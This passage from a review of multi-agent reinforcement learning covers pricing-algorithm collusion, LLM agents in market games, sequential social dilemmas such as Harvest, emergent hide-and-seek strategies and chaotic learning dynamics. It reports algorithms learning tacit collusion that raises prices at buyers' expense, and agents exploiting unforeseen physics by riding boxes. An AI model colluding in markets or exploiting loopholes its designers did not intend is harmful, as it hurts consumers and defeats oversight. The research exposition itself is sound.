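These results are consistent with the earlier failures. Whether Q-learners cooperate depends on the payoffs, what they remember, how they explore and their initial Q-values, and an experimenter can easily choose settings in which cooperation isn't stable or the learners never try it.

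### Pricing algorithms

Competing sellers also face a social dilemma. They all earn more if they all keep prices high, but each can gain customers by undercutting the rest. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested how Q-learners behave in such a market.

In the basic version, two firms with identical costs sold similar but not identical products. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive level (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) to slightly above the monopoly level (the price that maximises the firms' combined profit). Each received both firms' prices from the previous period as input, used a discount factor of 0.95, and explored gradually less over time. The algorithms could not communicate and were not instructed to collude.

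Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 1,000 sessions for each. They counted a session as finished when neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. To measure the outcome, they used the profit gain

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination of settings. It fell with more competitors but remained substantial, going from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. The largest drop among the changes to the two-firm market came when a firm entered and left at random, which reduced the gain to less than 60%.

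The algorithms might have kept prices high only because they hadn't learned that undercutting is profitable. To test whether they had learned to cooperate, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period after training. The other algorithm cut its own price in the next period, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both prices then rose gradually, and the price war usually ended after five to seven periods.

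This punishment made the price cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and typically cost the deviating firm 3–4% of its discounted profit. The algorithms never learned the grim trigger, because they explored so much during training that one of them would soon have cut its price by chance, and both would have been stuck in a long price war.

Two other checks support this reading. Algorithms that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish anyone, made only small profit gains. The gain also shrank when the algorithms gave less weight to future profits, falling to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. Rounding to the available prices can account for most of the remaining gain.

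An observer could have predicted these algorithms' profits fairly well, but not the pricing strategies that produced them. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, both firms settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions. In another 37% they charged different constant prices, although the firms were identical, and in the rest their prices cycled. The punishments also varied between sessions.

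Cooperation was also specific to each pair of algorithms. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Machine learning researchers usually want learning agents to cooperate. But when sellers' algorithms cooperate in a market, the sellers gain at the buyers' expense, and competition authorities treat this as harmful. It is also hard to prosecute when the algorithms learn to do it on their own, because antitrust policy mostly targets explicit agreements and these algorithms leave no trace of one. Calvano and colleagues see one advantage for regulators, who could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated market. They cannot do this with a human manager.

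A study of German petrol stations, cited by Bertrand and colleagues, provides some evidence from real markets. Machine-learning pricing tools spread among the stations after 2017, and profit margins rose only where several competitors used them. That fits the idea that algorithms learn to keep prices high together, but it doesn't show how the stations' software works, which firms rarely disclose.

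### Collusion or incomplete learning

Critics have questioned whether high prices in such simulations come from cooperation. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compares two ways for an algorithm to update its estimates of how much each price is worth. In asynchronous learning, the algorithm updates only the estimate for the price it charged, as ordinary Q-learning does. In synchronous learning, it also works out what every other price would have earned against the rival's price and updates those estimates too.

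The basic market has two sellers of identical goods, which cost 2 per unit, and customers who will pay up to 10. The algorithms place no value on future profit, so the threat of a price war cannot influence them. Synchronous learners quickly converged to prices just above cost, while asynchronous learners settled at much higher prices.

Suppose both sellers charge 8 and share one unit of demand, which earns them 3 each. Cutting the price to 7.9 would win the whole market and earn 5.9. But an asynchronous learner may have tried 7.9 earlier, when its rival was cheaper, and sold nothing. The low estimate from that attempt stays in its table and makes 8 look better, so it doesn't try 7.9 again. The high price lasts because both sellers underestimate what a price cut would earn.

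Random exploration lowered prices only a little in these simulations, although it should correct such estimates, and charging random prices is costly for a firm. Prices fell much more when Asker and colleagues gave the algorithms the information that demand falls as the price rises. Adding competitors also lowered prices, and five asynchronous sellers showed little tendency to settle above competitive prices.

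When the algorithms did value future profit and remembered past prices, even synchronous learners charged more than the competitive price, though significantly less than asynchronous ones. Part of this increase came from the threat of retaliation. But prices were also high when the algorithms could not react to past prices, so Asker and colleagues concluded that a significant part of the increase had nothing to do with punishment.

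Abada and Lambin (2023) reached a similar conclusion about an electricity market in which algorithms operate batteries that buy and sell power. The algorithms received only past market prices and their own payoffs, and quickly arrived at outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin show that imperfect exploration could produce these outcomes without sophisticated strategies. They also found that a regulator could push the market towards better outcomes by intervening while the algorithms were still learning.

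Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They point out that in about half the sessions of their main experiment, each algorithm's strategy was a best response to the other's at the prices they actually charged. The algorithms were close to that in the other sessions, and the profit they missed averaged 0.2% across the whole experiment. Prices were no lower when the algorithms came closer to optimal play, and across settings, harsher punishment went with higher profit. So incomplete learning cannot be the main explanation in those simulations.

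The disagreement partly reflects different set-ups. When the algorithms had no memory, Calvano and colleagues found little extra profit, whereas Asker and colleagues found high prices. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms explored far more and sold goods that were not perfect substitutes, and either difference could matter. Telling the two explanations apart in a new case requires testing how the algorithms respond to a price cut, because the price level looks the same either way.

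The cause makes little difference to buyers, who pay the higher price either way, but it affects what a regulator or a rival firm can do about high prices. Better information about demand removes high prices caused by poor learning, but a seller that has learned to expect a price war if it undercuts will keep its price high even if it knows exactly what undercutting would earn today.

### Training time and identical algorithms

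Another objection is that the algorithms learn far too slowly to matter. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, learning took 850,000 periods on average. If a firm changed its price every five minutes, that would take about eight years.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's own objective. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, profit a hundred periods away is worth only 0.6% of the same profit today, so a firm that discounted its profits this way would not care what happens after hundreds of thousands of periods. They also object that the simulated competitors are committed to using the same algorithm, which real competitors might not be.

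Calvano and colleagues accept that the time the algorithms need to learn is an open problem, but argue that it may be less serious than it looks. Profits began to rise long before the strategies settled. Firms would probably also train their algorithms in simulation before using them, and a full session takes only seconds of computing time.

Training in simulation is only a partial answer, as the experiment with new partners shows. Two firms that had trained separately would start out close to competitive prices and would still have to learn to coordinate, which took tens of thousands of periods in the experiment. That is a long time in goods markets, but it could be hours or days in financial markets, where trades happen much faster.

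Some algorithms learn faster than Q-learning with a table, which updates one entry at a time. A neural network, for example, can generalise from one price to similar ones. The results on batches and neural networks in the prisoner's dilemma suggest that agents can still cooperate when they use such methods, but that game has only two actions, and a pricing algorithm may have a hundred.

The objection that the algorithms are identical is harder to dismiss. Calvano and colleagues agree that programs of the same kind may coordinate more easily and that pairings of different algorithms need more study. In the proof for the prisoner's dilemma, the players are exact copies. A market where all firms buy the same pricing software would be closer to these experiments than one where each firm develops its own.

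### Language-model agents

A language model can reason about a game from a written description, so it does not need hundreds of thousands of periods to find a strategy. This removes the objection that training takes too long, but it makes the outcome depend on the instructions the model is given.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested agents based on Google's Gemini Pro in two games, one in which they bid for shares of a fixed resource and one in which they chose quantities in a market. Each agent ran in its own session and could not see the others' reasoning. When the prompt told the agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, repeated play led to the Nash equilibrium. When it told them to maximise their total profit over many rounds, they changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on where they started. When the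 prompt left out the number of rounds, play became unstable and varied strongly between models.

The agents did cooperate under a third kind of prompt. In a bidding game with two equal agents, the equilibrium bid is 0.5 and each earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares of the resource but earn 0.9 each. The agents moved towards such low bids, and their combined payoff approached the maximum. In their written reasoning, they cited fairness and the benefit of continuing to signal cooperation. Yao and colleagues also found that agents cooperated less as the last round approached, and that they almost stopped considering the others' payoffs once an agent deviated.

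This is weak evidence that language models collude by themselves. In the prompt that Yao and colleagues print for the bidding game, they tell the agent that everyone gains if all bids fall, and advise it to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. This is essentially the reciprocal strategy that the pricing algorithms had to learn by trial and error. Cooperation also failed in larger groups when the agents could see only the total of all bids, which suggests that they needed to know who had deviated. Whether low bids count as cooperation again depends on whose payoffs are included. The combined payoff covers only the bidders, and when two bids fall from 0.5 to 0.1, the seller receives 0.2 instead of 1.

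Yao and colleagues cite mixed results from other work on language models in markets. In some research, agents reached prices above the competitive level, but in several studies, popular models behaved so inconsistently that their choices looked almost random. Further training could also change how the models behave, since standard reinforcement learning can push them towards greedy play. The prompt's wording, the information each agent receives and the choice of model all seem to affect whether agents compete or cooperate, and a firm could change any of these without intending to collude.

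## How scarcity, time and reward design tip the outcome

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates or defects with a single action, and a fixed table gives the payoffs. Most real dilemmas take longer. A fishing crew overfishes through hundreds of small decisions, has to learn how to fish first, and may see the damage only once the stock has collapsed. In games of this kind, the same learning algorithm can produce peaceful agents in one environment and aggressive agents in another, even when the environments differ only in how fast the food grows back.

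### Cooperation as a property of policies

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to model such situations. It is a Markov game in which cooperation and defection describe whole policies instead of single moves. Because a policy can be more or less cooperative, the researcher picks a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks its rival, and sets two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither.

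To check whether a game is a dilemma, the researcher pairs policies from the two groups, lets them play, and averages their returns. This gives a two-by-two payoff table with R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

The third condition means that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. Leibo and colleagues call T > R greed and P > S fear. The prisoner's dilemma has both, but their definition requires only one. This makes it broader than the usual definition, because defection doesn't have to bring a higher reward than cooperation against every co-player.

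### Gathering

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a fixed delay. Either agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set number of steps. Removing the other agent earns no reward, but it lets the remaining agent collect apples alone during that time.

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of independent deep Q-learners for 40 million steps, varying how long apples took to reappear and how long a hit removed the rival. They measured defection by how often the agents fired. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when removals lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

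A rough calculation shows why there should be a tipping point. Suppose an agent can pick at most 0.2 apples per step, needs 10 steps to aim and hit its rival, and then has 25 steps to itself:

| Apples growing per step | Apples per step for each agent when sharing | Apples per step when alone | Gain from 25 steps alone | Apples lost while aiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
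| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |

Tagging is worthwhile only in the first row. If a hit removed the rival for 5 steps instead of 25, the gain there would fall to 0.25 apples, too little to make tagging worthwhile. The calculation leaves out retaliation, which matters in the real game. Two aggressive agents usually end up tagging each other in turn, so each gets some time alone. An agent that never fires at an aggressive rival gets none, which is the fear part of the dilemma.

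Patience, meaning a high discount factor, supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in Gathering it made agents more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues think this is because tagging takes time now and brings extra apples later. Patience would then favour whichever behaviour has the delayed reward, which may be an attack. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents didn't learn to tag.

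### Wolfpack and the difficulty of learning

In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt one prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Leibo and colleagues treated hunting alone as defection. Joint captures became more common when the bonus for them was larger or the radius was wider. The wolves cooperated in two ways. Some met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

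Most of the dilemmas in Gathering had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and so did some versions of Wolfpack. The payoff tables alone would therefore suggest that the two games respond to changes in the same way. They did for two of the three properties of the learners that Leibo and colleagues varied:

| Change to both agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
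| Larger store of past experience | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

The last row reflects the fact that a larger network makes the harder behaviour easier to learn, and that behaviour is defection in Gathering but cooperation in Wolfpack. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while mostly ignoring its rival, but tagging requires aiming at a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simple, but hunting together requires coordination.

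This explanation fits the results well, although the evidence comes from two games and two network sizes. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary for DeepMind's website, adds that the larger network was more aggressive in Gathering at every level of scarcity tested. The explanation implies that predicting agents' behavior requires knowing whether they will find cooperation or defection easier to learn, as well as what each earns.

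### A shared resource that can run out

Apples in Gathering always grow back. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies a larger game, often called Harvest, in which agents can destroy their food supply. An empty spot has a 10% chance per step of growing an apple if more than four apples remain nearby, 5% if three or four remain, and 1% if one or two remain. If none remain nearby, nothing grows there until the next episode. Each agent gains from picking an apple now, but slower growth leaves less food for the whole group.

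A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the task itself was not too difficult for the algorithm. A group of independent learners went through three phases:

- For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. They learned not to use their tagging beam, because it brought no benefit.
- Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map in each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
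- After about 1,500 episodes, the harvest recovered. Agents had learned to tag one another when apples were scarce, and later did so even when apples were more plentiful. A tagged agent was out for 25 steps, so fewer agents were harvesting at any moment and the apples had time to grow back.

By the end, the group collected slightly more than it had at the start. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the final policies were much less sustainable. *Gossip Agents* (2026) reports the same sequence of exploration, collapse and strategic use of the beam in its own version of Harvest.

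These results clearly show drift during training. Depending on when they stopped, a researcher would have described peaceful agents with plenty of food (episode 800), a collapse (episode 1,400) or a violent group that feeds itself well (episode 4,000). More skill also made every agent worse off for a while, which doesn't happen to a competent learner in an unchanging environment.

The experiment also suggests that tagging is not always defection. In Gathering it only shifts apples from one agent to another, but in Harvest it protects the stock. Agents can still tag too much. When Perolat and colleagues compared groups with different numbers of taggers late in training, taggers always earned more than non-taggers, so the equilibrium was for every agent to tag. But the average return was highest when seven agents did not tag.

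When only one of twelve agents could tag, it drove the others out of a small territory, harvested there sustainably and earned more than they did, while they stripped the remaining land. When all agents could tag, the layout of the map determined who benefited. If walls divided the map into regions with a single entrance, rewards became much more unequal, because the first agent to learn to guard a region could keep most of its apples. The other agents eventually caught up when the regions were equally rich, but never did when one region was richer. With several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

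### Changing the reward, and who pays

Instead of changing the environment, a designer can change what the agents want. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. With N agents, agent i learns from

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

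where rᵢ is its own reward and the sums run over all the other agents j. The α term is a penalty for having less than others, roughly envy, and the β term is a penalty for having more, roughly guilt. Agents rarely collect apples at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

Groups of five agents played Harvest and Clean Up, the river-cleaning game. In both games, agents could fine each other with a beam that subtracted 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. Agents without the extra terms failed to cooperate in either game.

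With guilt, the agents solved Clean Up. Two of the five regularly cleaned the river, and the group's total return was high. An agent with more apples than the others can reduce its guilt fastest by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for everyone else. Envy didn't help, because fining another agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while a single envious agent was enough to make the whole group harvest sustainably. Suppose that α is 5, the value that worked best, and that one agent has recently collected 10 apples while the other four have 2 each. An envious agent among the four has a utility of 2 − (5/4) × 8 = −8. If it fines the leader, its own reward drops to 1 and the leader's to −40. Its utility rises to 1 − (5/4) × 3 = −2.75, because it now envies only the three agents with 2 apples. The envious agent therefore benefits from fining the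 leader, and the others learn to harvest less to avoid being fined.

Both solutions place the burden of cooperation on particular agents. In Clean Up, the two cleaners give up time in the apple field while the other three eat. All five have the same reward function, so it doesn't determine which two will clean. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit, since cooperation requires a large share of them and a selfish agent in such a group could eat without cleaning. In Harvest, the agents that harvest too much are fined, and the fines offset a huge part of what the group gained from having more apples.

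When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra terms for guilt and envy, the benefit disappeared. This supports their explanation that the terms work by penalising overharvesting immediately, long before the agents run out of apples. But the method requires each agent to see the others' recent rewards.

Later work also adds social preferences to the reward. Some researchers set how much weight an agent gives to others' rewards (its social value orientation), and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines altruism with fairness. A fixed formula can still fail when conditions change. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) points out that scarcity and abrupt changes in the environment make cooperation harder to maintain.

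### Strategies the designers did not foresee

So far the designers knew roughly what the agents could do and were unsure only which behaviour they would learn. In a richer environment, they may not know what is possible. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. No reward depended on using an object. After some simple running and chasing, new strategies appeared in this order:

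| Episodes of training | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers climb in over ramps |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

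Baker and colleagues had predicted the chasing and the shelters, according to *Quanta Magazine*. They had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps. Agents could ride on boxes because they could push themselves along without touching the ground and could hold on to the box beneath them. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies.

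Hide-and-seek is a zero-sum game between two teams, so it reveals little about when agents with mixed motives cooperate. But it does illustrate the difference between repeatable and predictable behavior. The stages also appeared when each agent had its own network instead of sharing one, which suggests that the sequence was fairly repeatable, even though nobody could have foreseen it before the first run. A smaller trial would not have revealed it either, because with training batches a quarter of the default size or less, the agents never reached the stage of defending against ramps. Fewer stages also appeared when Baker and colleagues varied the environment less during training.

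Jordan Terry searched systematically for unforeseen behaviour for a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Maryland, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Systems for Evaluation and Applications to Complex Systems*. For each of 12 environments, Terry tried 150 to 400 combinations of training settings, kept the 16 best, and trained agents ten times with each. Terry then watched videos of the agents that scored above a chosen threshold and sorted their behaviour by eye. The abstract reports over a hundred emergent behaviours, most of them unknown to the environments' creators.

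That number needs some caution. The thesis's own list by environment adds up to 86, and 63 of those come from four versions of one cooperative game in which pistons roll a ball across the screen. Some entries are combinations, such as building a ramp and then tapping the ball. Terry also describes as anecdotal the evidence that the behaviours were new to the environments' makers.

Harvest is the clearest mixed-motive game in the set. In the version from Melting Pot, a benchmark that reuses such environments, groups of 16 agents produced five behaviours. Some agents guarded one patch of apples, some drove others away from a much larger area, some shared the defence of a patch, some stripped whole regions, and some ran from patch to patch. All five behaviours came from groups that scored above the same threshold, so researchers could not have distinguished them by score alone.

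One combination of training settings produced all five behaviours in Harvest, but in every other environment with more than two behaviours, no single combination produced them all. Repeating an experiment with new seeds but the same settings can therefore miss outcomes that appear only under other settings. Terry applies this criticism to the AI Economist, a project that used learning agents to search for good tax policies. The project trained its agents repeatedly with only one combination of settings, so other combinations might have led to different behaviour and made a different tax policy look best.

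### Finding the tipping point in advance

In small models, researchers can now calculate where the outcome changes. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) does this for large populations of Q-learners that share a resource. It follows the average level of cooperation and the state of the resource instead of simulating every agent. Under one set of payoffs, where a depleted resource makes defection more attractive, the outcome depended on how fast the resource responded to the agents' behaviour, even though the incentives stayed the same. At response times of 0.1, 2 and 5, the resource ran out before cooperation could spread, and the population kept defecting. At 10, the resource declined slowly enough for the agents to learn to cooperate.

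The agents' starting policies can matter as much as how fast the resource declines. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) analyses two agents in a prosperous environment. If either defects, the environment degrades to a state where both earn nothing. With little exploration, only about half of the possible starting policies led to cooperation, and agents with a strong initial preference for defecting stayed trapped in defection. More exploration helped them escape because they cooperated by chance more often, which kept the environment prosperous for longer.

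Exploration doesn't always help agents cooperate. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it harms cooperation among agents on a grid that play with their four neighbours and all share one policy. Too much exploration also prevented cooperation in Bertrand and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma. The effect probably depends on what the random actions disrupt. They can free agents from mutual defection, but they can also look like defection to a partner that reciprocates.

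A more cautious approach is to map the outcomes over a range of settings. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes such a map for two learners in the prisoner's dilemma, with the learning rate on one axis and the discount factor on the other. The map has separate regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and complete defection. Near the edges of the high-cooperation region, the two players also earned visibly different rewards, so an average for the pair would hide part of the change.

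Such maps are practical when there are two settings to vary and each run takes little compute. Harvest has many more settings, including the regrowth rule, the layout of the walls, the number of agents and the length of a time-out. Faster software makes broader searches possible, which is partly why Guo and colleagues built SocialJax. But a search can only cover the settings and behaviours that somebody thought to measure, and the hide-and-seek team would not have thought of box riding.

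The same dilemmas arise for agents that don't learn by trial and error. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) proves that a harvesting game for language models meets the conditions for a sequential social dilemma. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses programs as the agents' policies in Gathering and a cleaning game. Programs that looked only a short way ahead for each agent recreated the dilemma. Optimising the agents' joint result produced the cooperative programs, which were not an equilibrium among self-interested agents.

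## Learning that cycles or turns chaotic instead of settling

Suppose one agent controls a number x and wants the product xy to be as small as possible, while a second agent controls y and wants the product to be as large as possible. The only equilibrium of this zero-sum game is x = y = 0, where neither agent can change the product by moving alone. Both agents follow their gradients at the same time, with a step size of 0.1:

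x ← x − 0.1y

y ← y + 0.1x

If they start at x = 1 and y = 0, they circle the equilibrium and slowly move away from it:

| Updates | x | y | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 1.17 |
| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 | 1.26 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 1.37 |
| 100 | −1.41 | −0.85 | 1.64 |

The squared distance after an update is (x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²), so the distance grows by about 0.5% per update and is 1.64 times as large after 100 updates. Smaller steps slow this growth. With a step size of 0.01, a full circle takes 628 updates instead of 63, and the distance grows by 3% per circle instead of 37%. But no step size brings the agents closer to the equilibrium, and with infinitely small steps they would stay on the same circle.

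More data would not help these agents, because their gradients are already exact. Non-stationarity alone keeps them from settling, even with no noise, hidden information or neural networks.

### Descent and rotation

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, explain such cycles by looking at how each agent's gradient changes when any of the agents changes its parameters. They collect these second derivatives in a matrix H and split it in two:

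H = S + A, where S = (H + Hᵀ)/2 and A = (H − Hᵀ)/2

Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped. In the symmetric part S, two agents affect each other's gradients equally. In the antisymmetric part A, the effects are equal in size but opposite in sign.

If A is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game. The agents' gradients are then all slopes of one function, so learning together amounts to ordinary gradient descent on that function. If S is zero everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations of classical mechanics. Learning then conserves a quantity, as a frictionless pendulum conserves energy, and this produces the cycles. In the xy game, that quantity is x² + y².

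For two players with payoff matrices P and Q, S depends on P + Q and A depends on P − Q. The sum reflects the interests the players share, and the difference reflects their conflict. A mixed-motive game usually has some of each. For example, suppose a regulator decides whether to inspect a firm, and the firm decides whether to cheat. The regulator's payoff comes first:

| | Firm complies | Firm cheats |
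|---|---|---|
| **Regulator does not inspect** | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Regulator inspects** | 3, 2 | 1, −1 |

The regulator and the firm both prefer compliance without inspection to cheating with inspection, so their interests partly agree. Let m be the probability of an inspection and c the probability of cheating. The slope of the regulator's expected payoff in m is 2c − 1, and the slope of the firm's in c is 1 − 4m. The regulator's slope therefore changes by +2 per unit of c, and the firm's by −4 per unit of m. The average of these, −1, is the symmetric part, and half their difference, 3, is the antisymmetric part. The antisymmetric part is larger in magnitude, so rotation dominates. Frequent cheating leads to more inspections, which make cheating unprofitable. Once the firm complies, the regulator inspects less, and cheating becomes profitable again.

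The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no rotation. With the payoffs used earlier, each player's slope changes at a rate of −1 as the other cooperates more, so the two effects are equal and A is zero. If p and q are the probabilities of cooperating, both players climb the same function, −p − q − pq, which is highest when both always defect. A potential function like this makes learning easy to predict, but the outcome can still be bad for everyone.

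When a game contains both descent and rotation, the step size can determine whether learning settles. Suppose each agent in the xy game also receives a small penalty for moving away from zero: 0.05x² for the first agent and 0.05y² for the second. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium falls to 61% of its starting value after 100 updates, but with a step size of 0.3, it grows to 4.6 times that value. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that rotation can require step sizes so small that training becomes impractically slow.

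Their remedy, symplectic gradient adjustment, uses A to correct the direction of each update. In the xy game, the correction pulls the agents straight towards the equilibrium. If the pull is as strong as the rotation and the step size is 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium shrinks to about 1/20,000 of its initial value in 100 updates. But calculating the correction requires derivatives of the other agents' losses, so the method is better suited to a designer who controls all the agents than to rivals.

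The split applies only to the derivatives of the gradients at each point. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a whole game cannot, in general, be written as a potential game plus a Hamiltonian one, and offers two ways to split the gradients themselves. In games made up only of the part that resists descent, learning may diverge. Under further conditions it is recurrent, which means that from almost any start it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

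### Chaos in random games

The games above have only one or two parameters per player, and their cycles are regular. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) asked what happens when two players have many possible moves and nobody has designed the payoffs to cause trouble. Each player keeps a score Qᵢ for every move i, called its attraction, and updates it by

Qᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α)Qᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ yⱼ(t)

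The sum is the move's expected payoff, where Πᵢⱼ is the payoff of move i against the co-player's move j, and yⱼ is the probability that the co-player picks j. The player then chooses move i with probability

xᵢ(t) = exp(βQᵢ(t)) / Σₖ exp(βQₖ(t))

The memory loss α determines how quickly old payoffs fade. At α = 0.1, a payoff loses half its weight in about 7 steps, and at α = 0.001 it takes about 700. The intensity of choice β determines how strongly the player favours moves with high scores. Players update the scores of all moves, including those they did not play, so the process involves no chance once the game and the starting strategies are fixed.

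The ratio of α to β matters most. If one move steadily earns 1 more per round than another, its attraction ends up higher by 1/α, and the player chooses it exp(β/α) times as often. With β = 0.01, that is 1.1 times as often at α = 0.1 but 22,000 times as often at α = 0.001. Players with short memories therefore stay close to random play and respond only mildly to each other, while players with long memories can swing from almost never using a move to almost always using it.

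Galla and Farmer drew the payoffs at random for games with 50 moves per player. Γ is the correlation between the two players' payoffs, from −1 in a zero-sum game through 0 for unrelated payoffs. Learning was stable near Γ = −1 with short memory. With long memory and Γ near 0, the strategies never settled. Some repeated in a cycle, and others were chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two starting points grew exponentially. If a difference grows by 1% per step, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity itself in about 1,400 steps.

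In the most irregular example Galla and Farmer show, a move could be very likely for a short time and then fall to a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². The players' combined payoffs changed in bursts separated by calm periods, a pattern they compare to financial markets. They also conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method that relies on past data, but their simulations support this only indirectly because they all use one family of learning rules.

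Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to more players. For two players, the typical outcomes are:

| Payoffs | Short memory | Long memory |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly opposed (Γ = −1) | One stable point | One stable point, unless memory is perfect |
| Partly opposed (Γ between −1 and 0) | One stable point | Cycles or chaos |
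| Positively correlated (Γ above 0) | One stable point | One of several stable points |

The xy game is zero-sum but never settles, unlike the games in the first row, because its agents never forget. Memory loss pulls players back towards random play, much as the small costs pulled x and y towards zero, and in a two-player zero-sum game any memory loss stops the cycling. With three or more players, even zero-sum games can be chaotic when memory is long.

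Players that reach a stable point in this model also don't necessarily play well. When their memory is short, that point is close to random play, and it is usually not a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

As the number of players p grows, learning becomes harder to stabilise. For unrelated payoffs and a very large number of moves, Sanders and colleagues calculate that learning settles on a single point only if

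α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e ≈ 2.718. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 16.4 for a hundred. With negatively correlated payoffs, the unstable region eventually covers every fixed choice of α/β. The simulations agree well with the theory for two players with 50 moves each. For five players, the computer could handle only four moves each, and the match was rougher.

Researchers can use these results to estimate whether learning will settle, given the number of players, the ratio α/β and Γ, even if the exact path of the strategies cannot be predicted. The estimate applies to typical random games, however, and a game with a special structure can behave quite differently.

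### Policy gradients that avoid the equilibrium

Galla and Farmer's players choose from a list of moves, but agents that control machines usually choose continuous quantities, such as a force or a steering angle. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) studied one of the simplest continuous cases in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*. Several agents act on a shared system whose next state is a linear function of its current state and their actions. Each agent receives a penalty that grows with the square of its own action and the square of the system's distance from zero. It chooses its action by multiplying the state by a few learned numbers.

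A single agent that follows its gradient in such a system converges to the optimal policy. In the zero-sum version with two agents, policy gradients always converge if they start close enough to an equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues showed that neither guarantee extends to mixed motives. They proved that all the agents' gradients vanish only at Nash equilibria, so learning can settle only there. Yet some of these equilibria are saddle points of the learning process, which attract in some directions and repel in others. Agents that start at random near such a point almost never reach it.

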